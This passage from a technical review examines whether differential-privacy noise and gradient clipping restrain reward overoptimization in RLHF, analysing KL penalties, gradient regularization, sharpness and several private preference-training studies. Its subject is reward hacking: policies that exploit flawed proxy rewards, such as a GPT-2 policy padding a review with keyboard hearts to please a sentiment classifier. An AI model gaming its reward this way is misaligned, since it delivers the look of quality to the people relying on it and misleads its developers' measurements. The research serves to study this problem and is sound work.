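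The Langevin formula resembles the ideal KL-penalized policy, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ). The exponential mechanism, a standard private method for choosing one option from a list, picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalized policy differs from this mechanism only in the factor π_ref. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) obtains the exponential mechanism from Langevin sampling with ever smaller steps. That result is for convex losses, and a language model's loss isn't convex.

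The factor π_ref makes a large difference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy gives the exploit with probability one in a million. The exploit scores 1 point more than the honest answer, and λ = 0.1. The penalized policy's odds of giving the exploit are

10⁻⁶ × e^10 ≈ 0.022,

so it gives the exploit about 2% of the time. Without π_ref, the exponential mechanism at the same temperature would favour the exploit by about 22,000 to 1.

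*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior that the reward updates. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check. Langevin noise has no such prior, and it samples parameters instead of responses. Increasing λ brings the policy back to the reference policy, while increasing the noise moves it towards random parameters. A short noisy run may still end close to the reference policy, but only because it started there and had little time to move.

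A KL penalty can also limit how far noise moves the policy. Near the reference policy, the penalty pulls back hardest in the directions where the outputs are most sensitive. Under the same quadratic approximation, and ignoring clipping, the divergence due to noise levels off at about Pτ/(2λ), regardless of the sensitivities. In the example, with λ = 0.1, that is less than 0.001 nats. Without the penalty, only the curvature of the reward limits this movement.

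### What kinds of solutions noisy training finds

Noise can also affect which solution training reaches when several fit the data equally well. A training method's tendency to favor some of these solutions is called an implicit bias, because the objective doesn't specify it. Training with small random batches often produces models that do better on new data than training with large ones, and Sander and colleagues investigated whether this still holds with added Gaussian noise.

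Earlier research had found that DP-SGD works better with small batches than with large ones, even when σ/B is the same. Sander and colleagues removed the clipping to see whether it was responsible. They trained an image classifier with 25 million parameters for 72,000 steps on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Small batches still did better, even though at a batch size of 128 the added noise had a larger norm than the gradient throughout training.

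This experiment shows that the ordinary randomness of drawing a batch remains useful under Gaussian noise. It isn't evidence that privacy noise helps, because only the randomness of drawing a batch varied, while the noise added to each update was equally strong at every batch size.

The evidence that Gaussian noise itself can help comes from a much simpler model, the diagonal linear network. Each of its effective weights is a difference of two squares, w₊² − w₋², so training is nonlinear even though the predictions are linear in the inputs. Sander and colleagues trained it on 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which mattered. Stochastic gradient descent came closer to the correct sparse solution than full-batch gradient descent, and adding Gaussian noise brought it closer still. In their analysis, the noise acts like a smaller starting value for the weights, which favours sparse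 solutions, but it also shifts the solution at random, and more noise causes a larger shift.

The theory requires noise that vanishes as the loss approaches zero. DP-SGD's noise doesn't vanish, and Sander and colleagues acknowledge that vanishing noise would destroy the privacy guarantee. The theory also leaves out clipping. Their experiment was designed so that the sparse solution was correct, but for a policy, the simplest way to raise a flawed proxy reward could be to make every answer longer.

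In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that noise can help in another simple case. Each example combines a signal that reveals its label with a patch of random values unique to that example. A small neural network trained by ordinary gradient descent can memorize the random patches, and its error on new examples then stays above 11%. With Gaussian noise in each update and early stopping, the error can fall below 1%. In their simulation with the strongest random patches, accuracy on new examples was 95% with the noise and 75% without it.

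The noise helps there by getting learning started. The network's units barely respond to small inputs, so their gradients are tiny at first. Accumulated noise pushes some units past a threshold where they respond more strongly, and the network then learns the signal. This helps the network avoid memorizing accidents of the data, but it doesn't suggest that noise would keep a policy from learning an error shared by every reward model. The update rule also has no clipping. Shi and colleagues cite other recent work in which private training needed a clearer signal than ordinary training, and in which memorization often persisted.

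Experiments on whether private training finds flatter solutions are inconclusive. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on 5,000 images with ε at 16, 32 and 64. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Stricter privacy gave flatter solutions. Every private run used the same clipping threshold, so the differences between those runs reflect the noise. But the noisier runs also learned more slowly, and sharpness normally rises during training, so their solutions may have been flatter only because they had made less progress. At the largest learning rate, sharpness under private gradient descent levelled off at or above the usual limit for ordinary training. Some earlier studies found that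 private training gives sharper solutions.

The effect of noise also depends on its source, so findings about batch noise don't automatically carry over to privacy noise. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the common view that random batches act as a temperature that favours flat regions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent instead prefers solutions where the gradient varies least between batches, and that these can be sharper when label errors are uneven. Privacy noise can't create that preference because it has the same spread at every solution.

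### Noise under Adam

Noise has a different effect under Adam, which divides each parameter's average gradient by √u. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, show that privacy noise leaves the average gradient unchanged in expectation but adds (σC/B)² to u, the running average of the squared gradient. The typical step becomes

η × average gradient / √(u₀ + (σC/B)²),

where u₀ is what u would have been without noise.

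When a parameter's gradient is perfectly steady and there is no noise, Adam moves the parameter by η per step, however small the gradient is. Adding noise cuts the average step to about 0.1η if the gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, but hardly changes it if the gradient is ten times that standard deviation. If the signal in the earlier example with a million parameters is steady and spread evenly over all of them, each parameter's gradient is only 1.7% of the noise's standard deviation, so the policy learns at about 1.7% of the speed it would have had without noise.

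Once the noise dominates u, doubling σ under Adam halves the signal's displacement, ηmBT/σ, and leaves the random displacement at about η√(TP). In plain gradient descent, it would instead double the random displacement and leave the signal's displacement unchanged. The ratio of signal to random displacement halves in both cases. With η = 10⁻⁶ and T = 200, the noise under Adam moves the policy about 0.014 and the signal moves it about 0.0034. Without noise, the same signal could have moved it 0.2.

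Noise under Adam therefore strongly supports claim 1. It could also support claim 2 in a run long enough to pass the peak in true reward, because the noise would make the policy reach the peak much later. A lower learning rate would also slow learning, and it would reduce the random displacement.

Noise slows the parameters with small gradients most, so its effect isn't exactly the same as that of a lower learning rate. To isolate this uneven slowing, Tang and colleagues trained with clipping but no noise, added a constant to u in place of the noise's contribution, and retuned the learning rate for each constant. Performance on a text-classification task still got worse as the constant grew, so retuning the learning rate couldn't make up for the uneven slowing. In another run on the same task, Adam with noise produced nearly the same training loss as private gradient descent with momentum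 and a matching learning-rate schedule.

Their remedy is to subtract (σC/B)² from u before dividing. The correction uses no extra privacy budget, since σ, C and B don't depend on the data, and it improved accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points on image, text and graph tasks. It would also be a useful control in experiments that train a policy. If private training with ordinary Adam limited overoptimization but the corrected version with the same clipping and noise did not, slower learning would be the most likely explanation.

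## Whether flat optima keep a reward model accurate

Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often do sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. Ideally, they would train the policy to raise the proxy reward while keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's own responses. Measuring that accuracy would take new human comparisons throughout training, so they penalize the squared length of the policy gradient instead:

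maximize J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They justify this in three steps. A gradient penalty favours flat optima. At a flat optimum, small changes to a response hardly change its proxy reward. And a policy without that robustness sits where the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is high.

### From a gradient penalty to flat optima

If the slope of J is at most g throughout a neighbourhood, moving the parameters a distance e within it changes J by at most ge, so J is nearly flat there when g is small.

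The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty makes sharp peaks harder to climb but doesn't lower them. One of the two bell-shaped peaks from the last section has height 3 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other has height 2 and standard deviation 1. With γ = 0.01, the slope on the side of the sharp peak reaches 18.2 where J is 1.8. The penalty there is 3.3, so the penalized objective is −1.5, well below the level ground around the peak. A policy that climbs in small steps would have to cross this dip. On the broad peak, the penalty never exceeds 0.015. However, the penalty doesn't push a policy away from the sharp peak if it is already near the top.

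### From flat optima to robust responses

In the theory, a response is a point in a continuous space. The policy produces an average response plus Gaussian noise Z of fixed spread, and training moves only the average. An optimum is flat if changing the parameters by any amount up to e lowers expected proxy reward by at most h. Parameter changes move the average response, so shifting every response by up to some distance w should also lower expected proxy reward by at most h.

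Call two responses a sharp pair if they lie within a distance c of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than k. Proposition 3.3 limits how often two responses from the policy form a sharp pair. If k/c > G,

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 P(‖Z‖ > r),

where G = h/w + βw/2 + β E‖Z‖ and r = (k/c − G)/β.

β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the proxy reward can change between responses. G limits the slope at the average response, so the slope within a distance r of that response is at most G + βr. Two responses in this region that are within c of each other can't differ in proxy reward by more than k, so at least one response in a sharp pair must be farther than r from the average.

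For example, if responses vary along one dimension with standard deviation 0.1, and c = 0.1, k = 2, w = 0.2, h = 0.8 and β = 40, then G is 11.2, r is 0.22, and at most 5.6% of pairs are sharp. Doubling β to 80 raises the bound above 100%, so it no longer limits the share of sharp pairs.

In the proposition, Ackermann and colleagues bound w only from above, using the largest effect that a parameter change of size e can have on the average response. A guarantee would require the smallest such effect, which could be far smaller.

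Flatness also matters less in this formula than it appears to. The proof assumes that parameter changes can move the average response in any direction. At an exact maximum, the slope of the averaged reward must then be zero, because otherwise some small move would increase that reward. G therefore shrinks to β E‖Z‖ for both sharp and broad peaks. A sharp peak differs in having a large β, which the proposition takes as given. The intuition still holds if β describes only the region the policy has reached, since a penalty could steer the policy towards a smoother region.

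### From robust responses to an accurate reward model

Proposition 3.4 concerns the excess loss, which is the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses minus the loss that the true reward would have. Suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and write p(x) for the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring a response that scores x points higher. If k > Lc, then

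excess loss ≥ 2 [p(k) − p(Lc)]² P(sharp pair).

With L = 5 and c = 0.1, the true rewards of two nearby responses differ by at most 0.5, so people would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. In a sharp pair with k = 2, the reward model predicts a preference of at least 88%. The two probabilities differ by at least 0.26, so by a standard inequality the excess loss on the pair is at least 2 × 0.26² ≈ 0.13. If 10% of pairs are sharp, the average excess loss over all pairs is at least 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69.

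The two propositions together show that flatness limits one source of error. They don't show that the loss is low at a flat optimum, because Proposition 3.4 gives only a lower bound on it. With no sharp pairs, that bound is zero, but the reward model can still be badly wrong in other ways.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that gradient regularization keeps a policy out of flat regions where the proxy reward is wrong. They warn that it might even cause reward hacking if such regions exist, but they saw no sign of this in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with such regions.

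A reward model that favours length could have no sharp pairs among similar answers and still be inaccurate. Suppose it adds 0.01 points per word up to 1,000 words and nothing after that. Two answers that differ by ten words then differ by at most 0.1 points, so they are not a sharp pair. But an 800-word answer scores 5 points more than a 300-word one. If the true reward is 1 point higher for the shorter answer, the reward model's expected loss on that comparison is 3.7, against 0.58 for the true reward. Past 1,000 words the reward is flat, so a gradient penalty would not push the policy back towards shorter answers.

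### How well the premises fit language models

Proposition 3.3 assumes that training can shift a model's average response by a small distance. A language model has no average response to shift, because it chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Proposition 3.4 doesn't make this assumption, but it still requires a distance between texts under which the true reward changes gradually.

If distance is measured by the number of edited characters, the true reward isn't gradual, because adding "not" to a sentence about a drug's safety can turn a good answer into a dangerous one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for instance in the internal representations of the model being trained. An answer with surplus brackets would then lie very close to the same answer without them. If the brackets raised the judge's score, the score would change sharply over a short distance,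 as the theory describes.

This choice makes it harder to satisfy the other premise, that the proxy reward is smooth. If a judge changes its score from 1 to 5 because of a bracket, its β is enormous under a distance based on meaning, and Proposition 3.3 then guarantees nothing. In maths, the true reward may not change gradually either. Ackermann and colleagues concede that it might be nonzero for only one correct answer in the required format.

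The same policy can also be flat or sharp depending on how its parameters are written down. For example, multiplying one of the two thin matrices in a low-rank adapter by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the policy's outputs unchanged, but it makes the curvature with respect to the matrix that was divided 100 times larger.

### Gradient norm, sharpness and loss in a summarization run

Since the theory doesn't strictly apply to language models, the experiments carry much of the weight. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the reference policy at intervals with the current policy. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the preferences. They tracked three quantities:

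- the length of the policy gradient
- sharpness, which they estimated by perturbing the parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in proxy reward
- the reward model's loss on pairs of responses from the current policy, with labels from the gold model.

After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's loss fell together. The next phase therefore began with a more accurate reward model.

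This pattern fits the theory, but it comes from one run in which every quantity followed the same cycle. Gradients usually shrink as training settles, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The loss can also change without the reward model getting better or worse, because the loss depends on which pairs the policy produces, and pairs with a clear difference in quality are easier to rank.

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the strength of the gradient regularization, using a Qwen2.5 policy of 0.5 billion parameters on the same task. Stronger regularization gave a lower reward-model loss on 4,096 pairs. With strong regularization, the loss could fall below its value at the start of training, which they never observed with a KL penalty or with reference resets. This is better evidence that the regularization has its own effect, because a policy that merely stayed near its starting point would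 have left the loss about the same. They also report higher win rates and accuracies, which a later section compares with those from KL penalties.

### Why DP-SGD doesn't impose the same penalty

The explicit penalty adds a term to the update that pushes training towards places where gradients are small. If g is the gradient of the loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the gradient of ½‖g‖² is Hg. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) covers an efficient way to estimate Hg by taking a tiny step εg, computing the gradient again, and dividing the change by ε. Clipping shortens a long gradient but doesn't push the policy towards places where gradients are shorter.

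Ordinary gradient descent also penalizes gradients slightly, as Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed. The reason is that it moves in discrete steps. A continuous descent on f lasting for time η moves the parameters by approximately

−ηg + ½η²Hg,

because the gradient changes along the way. A discrete step moves them by −ηg. To land in the same place, the continuous descent needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)Hg, which is what it would have on the modified loss

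f + (η/4)‖g‖².

Barrett and Dherin also found in experiments that this implicit penalty biases training towards flat minima. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each step on a random batch has the same kind of penalty on that batch's gradient. The average squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients, so small batches add some pressure towards solutions where different batches have similar gradients.

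Privacy noise adds no such pressure. If ω is the noise in the average gradient and P the number of parameters, then

E‖g + ω‖² = ‖g‖² + P(σC/B)².

The last term is the same everywhere, so it can't favour a flat region over a sharp one. Private training works best with large batches, which also reduce the variance between batches. Barrett and Dherin's formula may not apply when gradients are clipped, because an average of clipped gradients need not be the gradient of any loss.

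The implicit penalty is also small. Ackermann and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and γ = 10⁻³ in their maths runs with gradient regularization. At that learning rate, the implicit penalty of plain gradient descent would be hundreds of times weaker than their explicit penalty.

Those runs used Adam, whose implicit effect may even have the opposite sign. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves that Adam's version involves the sum of the gradient's absolute values and typically hinders reducing that sum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of reference resets to the implicit regularization of stochastic gradient descent, but they list Adam as the optimizer for their preference-training runs too. The gradient norm did fall after each reset, but Barrett and Dherin's result may not explain why.

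Uniform noise leads to flat solutions in one theoretical case. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* shows that deep linear networks reach the lowest possible sharpness when the errors in their labels are equally large in every direction. But unlike privacy noise, label errors enter training through the examples, so their effect on the gradient depends on the current parameters.

A toy example in *DPlis* (2021) tests privacy noise more directly. Its loss function has one flat minimum and one sharp minimum, both with a loss near zero. Over 100 runs, DP-SGD ended near the flat minimum in some and near the sharp one in others. When the researchers smoothed the loss function before running DP-SGD, it always ended near the flat minimum.

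### How sharp privately trained models are

Measurements on real networks disagree about whether private training finds flatter solutions. *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper loss surface with privacy than without for an image classifier trained on data divided among many clients. *Privacy-preserving Fine-tuning of Large Language Models through Flatness* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for a language model that classified the sentiment of sentences. Hussain and Fang mostly found flatter solutions with the small image classifier discussed in the last section. Their private runs with Adam never reached the usual limit on sharpness.

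| Work | Measure of sharpness | Private training compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | plots of the loss around the solution | sharper |
| Chen and colleagues | rise in loss along a random direction | sharper |
| Hussain and Fang, gradient descent | largest eigenvalue | flatter at smaller learning rates, at or above the usual limit at the largest |
| Hussain and Fang, Adam | largest eigenvalue after Adam's rescaling | below the usual limit in every run |

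Some of the disagreement may come from using different measures of curvature. The largest eigenvalue reflects only the sharpest direction, while the curvature along a random direction reflects the average over all directions. In a model with a million parameters, one direction with a curvature of 100 adds 0.0001 to that average. A private model could therefore have lower peak curvature but higher average curvature than an ordinary one.

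The training methods also differ. Shi and colleagues clipped each client's whole update, which combined several training steps, and they attribute part of the sharpness to noise that made the clients' models inconsistent. A single developer training one policy would not have that problem. Even after long training, Shi and colleagues' private model had a higher loss than the ordinary one, so the difference in sharpness may partly reflect how far each model had progressed in training.

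Hussain and Fang suggest that slow learning could explain why the findings differ, since longer private runs might end up as sharp as the ones others observed. If so, early stopping might provide the same flatness. None of the three groups separated the effect of clipping on sharpness from that of noise, and all three trained on supervised tasks. Nobody appears to have measured the sharpness of a language-model policy trained with DP-SGD against a learned reward.

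### Adding flatness to private training

Several groups have modified private training to seek flat minima, mainly because flat solutions tolerate noise better. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Differentially Private Sharpness-Aware Training* that, near a minimum, the norm of each example's gradient is at most the sharpness times the distance to the minimum. Clipping therefore removes less of the gradient near a flatter minimum. They also show that the same noise changes the next gradient less where the loss is flatter.

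Park and colleagues started with sharpness-aware minimization, which takes a step uphill and then updates the model with the gradient it finds there. This method uses every batch twice, which doubles the privacy loss. To stay within the same privacy budget, they cut the number of steps to about a quarter, and accuracy on one image task at ε = 3 fell from 61.8% to 51.8%. They then took the uphill step along the previous update's noisy gradient, which adds no privacy loss because that gradient is already private. Accuracy rose to 63.5%. In a separate measurement on the same dataset, this change lowered the largest eigenvalue by only 5%, from 137.2 to 130.3.

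*Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) instead penalizes the lengths of single-example gradients, which also limits the length of their average. *DP-FedPGN* (2025) applies a gradient penalty to training across many clients and reports a flatter loss surface than a sharpness-aware method produced. Chen and colleagues combined three flattening techniques and raised a private language model's accuracy on a question-answering benchmark from 83.7% to 90.7% at ε = 3. In all this work, the training labels are what the developers want the model to learn, so the gains are evidence that flatness helps private models learn, but they don't show that it stops them from exploiting a flawed reward.

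Combining DP-SGD with the explicit penalty of Ackermann and colleagues would be difficult. In one of their preference-training set-ups, the update amounts to 30 times the gradient after the tiny step minus 29 times the gradient before it. If each gradient had independent privacy noise, the update would have about 42 times as much noise as an ordinary private update. Taking the tiny step along the previous noisy gradient, as Park and colleagues do, would avoid this, because training could combine the two gradients for each example, clip the result and add noise only once.

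## What experiments with private preference training found

Several groups have trained language models privately on preferences, mostly to measure how much privacy reduces quality. Some of their results bear on overoptimization, though they weren't testing for it. If private training limits overoptimization, the true reward might rise as ε grows from very small values, because the policy learns more, and then fall as looser privacy lets the policy exploit the proxy reward. Two studies report scores that roughly follow this pattern, but neither is good evidence that private training limits overoptimization.

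### Private training on a sentiment score

Wu and colleagues ran the first experiments, with three sizes of GPT-2, an early open language model. In one task, the policy had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a public sentiment classifier trained on Twitter posts, so only the supervised and policy stages needed private training. The table gives the average reward on test prompts over three runs.

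| Policy | Before any training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.30 | 1.47 | 2.35 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.10 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 2.39 | 2.60 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |

GPT-2 Large scored slightly higher at ε = 8 than without privacy, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The classifier's score is the proxy reward, so this result shows only that private training raised the proxy about as much as ordinary training did, not that noise was beneficial. This is slight evidence against the idea that clipping and noise restrain the policy. The low scores at ε = 1, however, fit claim 1, that noise and clipping slow optimization.

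The private runs also used half as much data in each stage as the ordinary runs, policy batches 16 times as large, and 100 passes over the prompts instead of one. With these settings, the private runs would make about three-quarters as many policy updates. For GPT-2 Large, the private learning rate was a tenth of the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues could not find settings at which GPT-2 Large beat GPT-2 Medium in ordinary training, so the larger model's 3.32 may be lower than a well-tuned run would reach.

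Sample texts from Wu and colleagues suggest that private policies can exploit the classifier too. Given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", GPT-2 Large at ε = 4 produced text that called the film great and added four hearts made of keyboard symbols. The non-private policy produced text expressing love for Penn's work in baseball. Few readers would call either a good review, but a few samples aren't enough to tell which policy was worse. Wu and colleagues don't report a second measure of quality or the KL divergence for this task.

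### A score that falls as privacy loosens

Wu and colleagues' other task was summarizing Reddit posts, and here all three stages were private. They used 100,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 179,000 comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 prompts for the policy. They scored every finished policy with a reward model trained without privacy, which they expected to be more accurate than the private ones. For the private policies, this scorer is a little like a gold model, because none of them was trained against it.

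| Policy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

GPT-2 Large scored 1.14 at ε = 2, 1.06 at ε = 4 and 0.93 at ε = 8. The supervised model scored about 0.5 at each of these levels, so the policy's gain over it shrank by about a third as privacy loosened from ε = 2 to ε = 8. A useful limit on overoptimization would produce this pattern.

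There are more ordinary explanations. Wu and colleagues suspect the tuning, because they tuned the sentiment runs only at ε = 4, and they write that understanding the pattern would take a more extensive search. They give no repeat runs for summarization, so the size of chance variation is unknown. Of the other two policies, GPT-2 Medium lost only 0.06 between ε = 4 and ε = 8, and the smallest model kept improving.

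The proxy also changed with ε, because each privacy level had its own private reward model. The privacy accounting requires the reward model to be private. Otherwise, every policy update would depend on all the comparisons used to train that model, and DP-SGD would lose the protection it gets from sampling records at random. So the policy at ε = 8 had a different starting model, a different proxy and less noise than the policy at ε = 2, and any of these differences could have lowered its score.

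The private runs were also short, making one pass over 200,000 prompts in batches of 256, or about 780 updates. If the ordinary runs kept their settings from the sentiment task, as the paper says they mostly did, they made 64 times as many updates per prompt. A policy could overoptimize in 780 updates, but it would be surprising if a noisy one did.

GPT-2 Large's scores on a second measure, ROUGE-L, did not decline steadily across the three privacy levels. They were 14.6, 13.9 and 14.4. ROUGE-L measures the overlap in word sequences between a summary and one written by a person. It is a crude measure of quality, and ROUGE-L scores fell during ordinary policy training at all three model sizes.

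The ordinary policy's score of 1.49 doesn't show whether noise protected the private policies from overoptimization. The ordinary policy trained against the same reward model that scored it, so 1.49 is its proxy reward, which can be high even when a policy is overoptimized. A fair comparison would need a third reward model that none of the policies had trained against. If noise had protected the private policies, the ordinary one should be the most overoptimized and might score worst on that third model.

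At ε = 1, private policy training left all three policies scoring 0.09 to 0.22 points below the supervised models they started from.

### Tests with a known true reward

Cho and Sun avoided the problem of imperfect scorers by inventing a task in which the true reward is a known weighted sum of seven features. They compared three private methods at ε = 1, averaging over 30 trials:

- a private reward model alone, with the ideal penalized policy computed exactly from it
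- private RLHF, which trains a private reward model on half of the comparisons and makes private policy updates on the other half
- private DPO, which applies DP-SGD directly to the policy.

The first method adds no noise in the policy stage and the other two do, so the comparison bears on whether noise there helps. A policy's value, V, is again its penalized true reward. Cho and Sun also report a normalized gap,

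(V of the best policy − V of the trained policy) / (V of the best policy − V of the reference policy).

On the normalized gap, the best possible policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1, so anything above 1 is worse than no training. With a strong penalty (λ = 2) and 1,000 comparisons, the gap was 0.43 for the private reward model alone, 1.06 for private RLHF and 4.80 for private DPO. Private DPO did worse than the reference policy in all 30 trials.

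The next table shows the change in value relative to the reference policy. The best possible gain, calculated from the reported gaps, is about 0.06 at λ = 2 and 0.19 at λ = 0.5.

| Penalty and data | Private reward model alone | Private RLHF | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2, 100 comparisons | −0.070 | −0.268 | −0.374 |
| λ = 2, 1,000 comparisons | +0.032 | −0.003 | −0.214 |
| λ = 0.5, 100 comparisons | −0.135 | −0.100 | +0.013 |
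| λ = 0.5, 500 comparisons | +0.096 | +0.029 | +0.095 |
| λ = 0.5, 1,000 comparisons | +0.116 | +0.066 | +0.093 |

At λ = 2, a small drift from the reference policy that left true reward unchanged would explain private DPO's poor result. Each nat of divergence subtracts 2 points from the value, so a drift of 0.107 nats would lower it by 0.214. The value combines true reward and divergence in one number, so it can't show whether this happened.

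The order reverses with a weak penalty and little data. At λ = 0.5 and 100 comparisons, private DPO's gap was 0.176, against 0.323 for the private reward model alone. This could be a small-scale case of noise and clipping limiting overoptimization. With so few comparisons, the private reward model is inaccurate, and the weak penalty lets the exact policy exploit its errors. A noisy, clipped optimizer might exploit them less.

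But private DPO's average gain over the reference policy was 0.013, with a standard error of 0.016. No training at all would have left a gap of about 0.19, nearly the same as private DPO's. At best, this result supports claim 2 (ending nearer the best stopping point). Private RLHF also had noise in its policy stage, yet it ended below the reference policy in 77% of the trials.

The two methods also differ in more than noise, since one computes the exact optimum for a reward model and the other takes a limited number of steps on the DPO loss. We could credit the noise only if DPO without noise did worse on the same 100 comparisons. The closest available evidence suggests that noise makes the policy worse. At λ = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, reducing the noise by relaxing ε from 1 to 2 cut private DPO's gap from 0.043 to 0.022.

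The two methods were level by 500 comparisons, and the private reward model alone was ahead by 1,000. Preference datasets are usually much larger than this, but so are reward models. With 100 comparisons for seven features, the task has about 14 comparisons per parameter, while Cho and Sun's language-model experiment had about 16. Sampling error might therefore be comparable in the two, but the error from privacy should be far smaller in the larger language-model experiment. The task, like Cho and Sun's theory, also leaves out shared errors.

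### Varying the clipping threshold

Cho and Sun also varied the clipping threshold C, which is rare in this literature. At λ = 2 and ε = 1, they trained private DPO and private RLHF with C equal to L, 2L and 4L, where L is the maximum possible length of a feature vector. Both methods performed substantially worse as C increased.

The runs with the most clipping did best, but this isn't clear evidence for clipping because they also had the least noise. A fixed ε fixes the noise multiplier σ, so the noise, σC, quadruples when C goes from L to 4L. Cho and Sun attribute the damage at larger C to this extra noise, and argue that it outweighed any benefit from clipping less. Their explanation is plausible, but the sweep can't confirm it because it didn't vary clipping and noise separately.

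Separating the effects of clipping and noise would require varying the clipping threshold C while holding the noise scale σC constant. The privacy guarantee would then differ from run to run, so privacy researchers have good reason not to do this. Overoptimization can be studied without the guarantee, so those experiments could vary clipping and noise independently.

### Why ranking accuracy doesn't measure overoptimization

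In their language-model experiment, Cho and Sun started from Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model, and trained on 32,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. They then tested how often each method ranked the preferred response higher in 8,000 new pairs.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model alone | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
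| Private RLHF | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

These figures provide little evidence about overoptimization, because the test had the policies rank existing pairs of responses rather than write their own. A policy could rank the pairs well and still write badly, or the reverse.

The rows don't measure quite the same thing either. The reward model ranks responses by reward, while the policies rank them by total log-probability, which tends to be lower for longer responses whatever their quality. The policies also had 102,400 trainable parameters against the reward model's 2,049, so their noise vector was about seven times as long for the same σC. Private DPO's scores hardly changed with ε, so the private policies may have learned almost nothing, but Cho and Sun don't give the untrained model's score on this test for comparison.

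In one example that does involve generated text, a user asks for an executive's phone number, and the private reward model picks the best of several responses from the untrained chat model. It picked an invented number when choosing among 2 or 4 responses, but a refusal, which the raters preferred, when choosing among 8, 16 or 32. More optimization helped here, but choosing among 32 responses produces a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 nats from the reference policy, so the example stays close to that policy.

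### True reward plotted against divergence

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) came closest to a frontier test in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They wanted to protect all of a person's preference labels together, since one rater usually labels many comparisons. In their sentiment task, 2,500 people contributed 10 labels each. The proxy was the same Twitter-trained classifier that Wu and colleagues used, with its last layer privately retrained on film reviews. A different sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. During policy training, they recorded the true reward and the KL divergence every 10 steps.

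At equal KL divergence, true reward was higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 3, both for the proposed method and for all the private methods it was compared with. Stricter privacy therefore lowered the reward–KL frontier. Theory predicts this for noise in the reward stage, where it makes the proxy less accurate.

One of the comparison methods, randomized response, uses no clipping or gradient noise. It flips each label with probability

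1 / (1 + e^(ε/m)),

where m is the number of labels per person. With m = 10, that is 31% of labels at ε = 8 and 43% at ε = 3. It is hardly surprising that a reward model trained on such labels gives a worse frontier.

One proposed method replaces clipping with a filter. It averages each person's gradients, checks that most of these averages are close together, and tends to drop people whose averages are far from the rest. It can then add less noise, because no remaining person can shift the result much. At equal divergence, it reached a higher true reward than a version of DP-SGD that clips each person's average gradient. The filter and the smaller noise could both have contributed.

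On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those of the supervised model. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so training against the private reward models had made the policies worse than their starting point. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the new method won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. If privacy in the reward stage protected against overoptimization, the stricter setting, ε = 3, should have given better results.

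Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with ordinary PPO, without privacy, so their curves can't show how clipping and noise affect policy updates. The paper also doesn't report the proxy reward, so we can't compare results at equal proxy reward.

### A peak at moderate privacy

The other study with a peak is by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. They trained three models with DPO and PPO at eight privacy levels and scored the responses to 300 prompts with a public reward model that played no part in the training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, the scores were:

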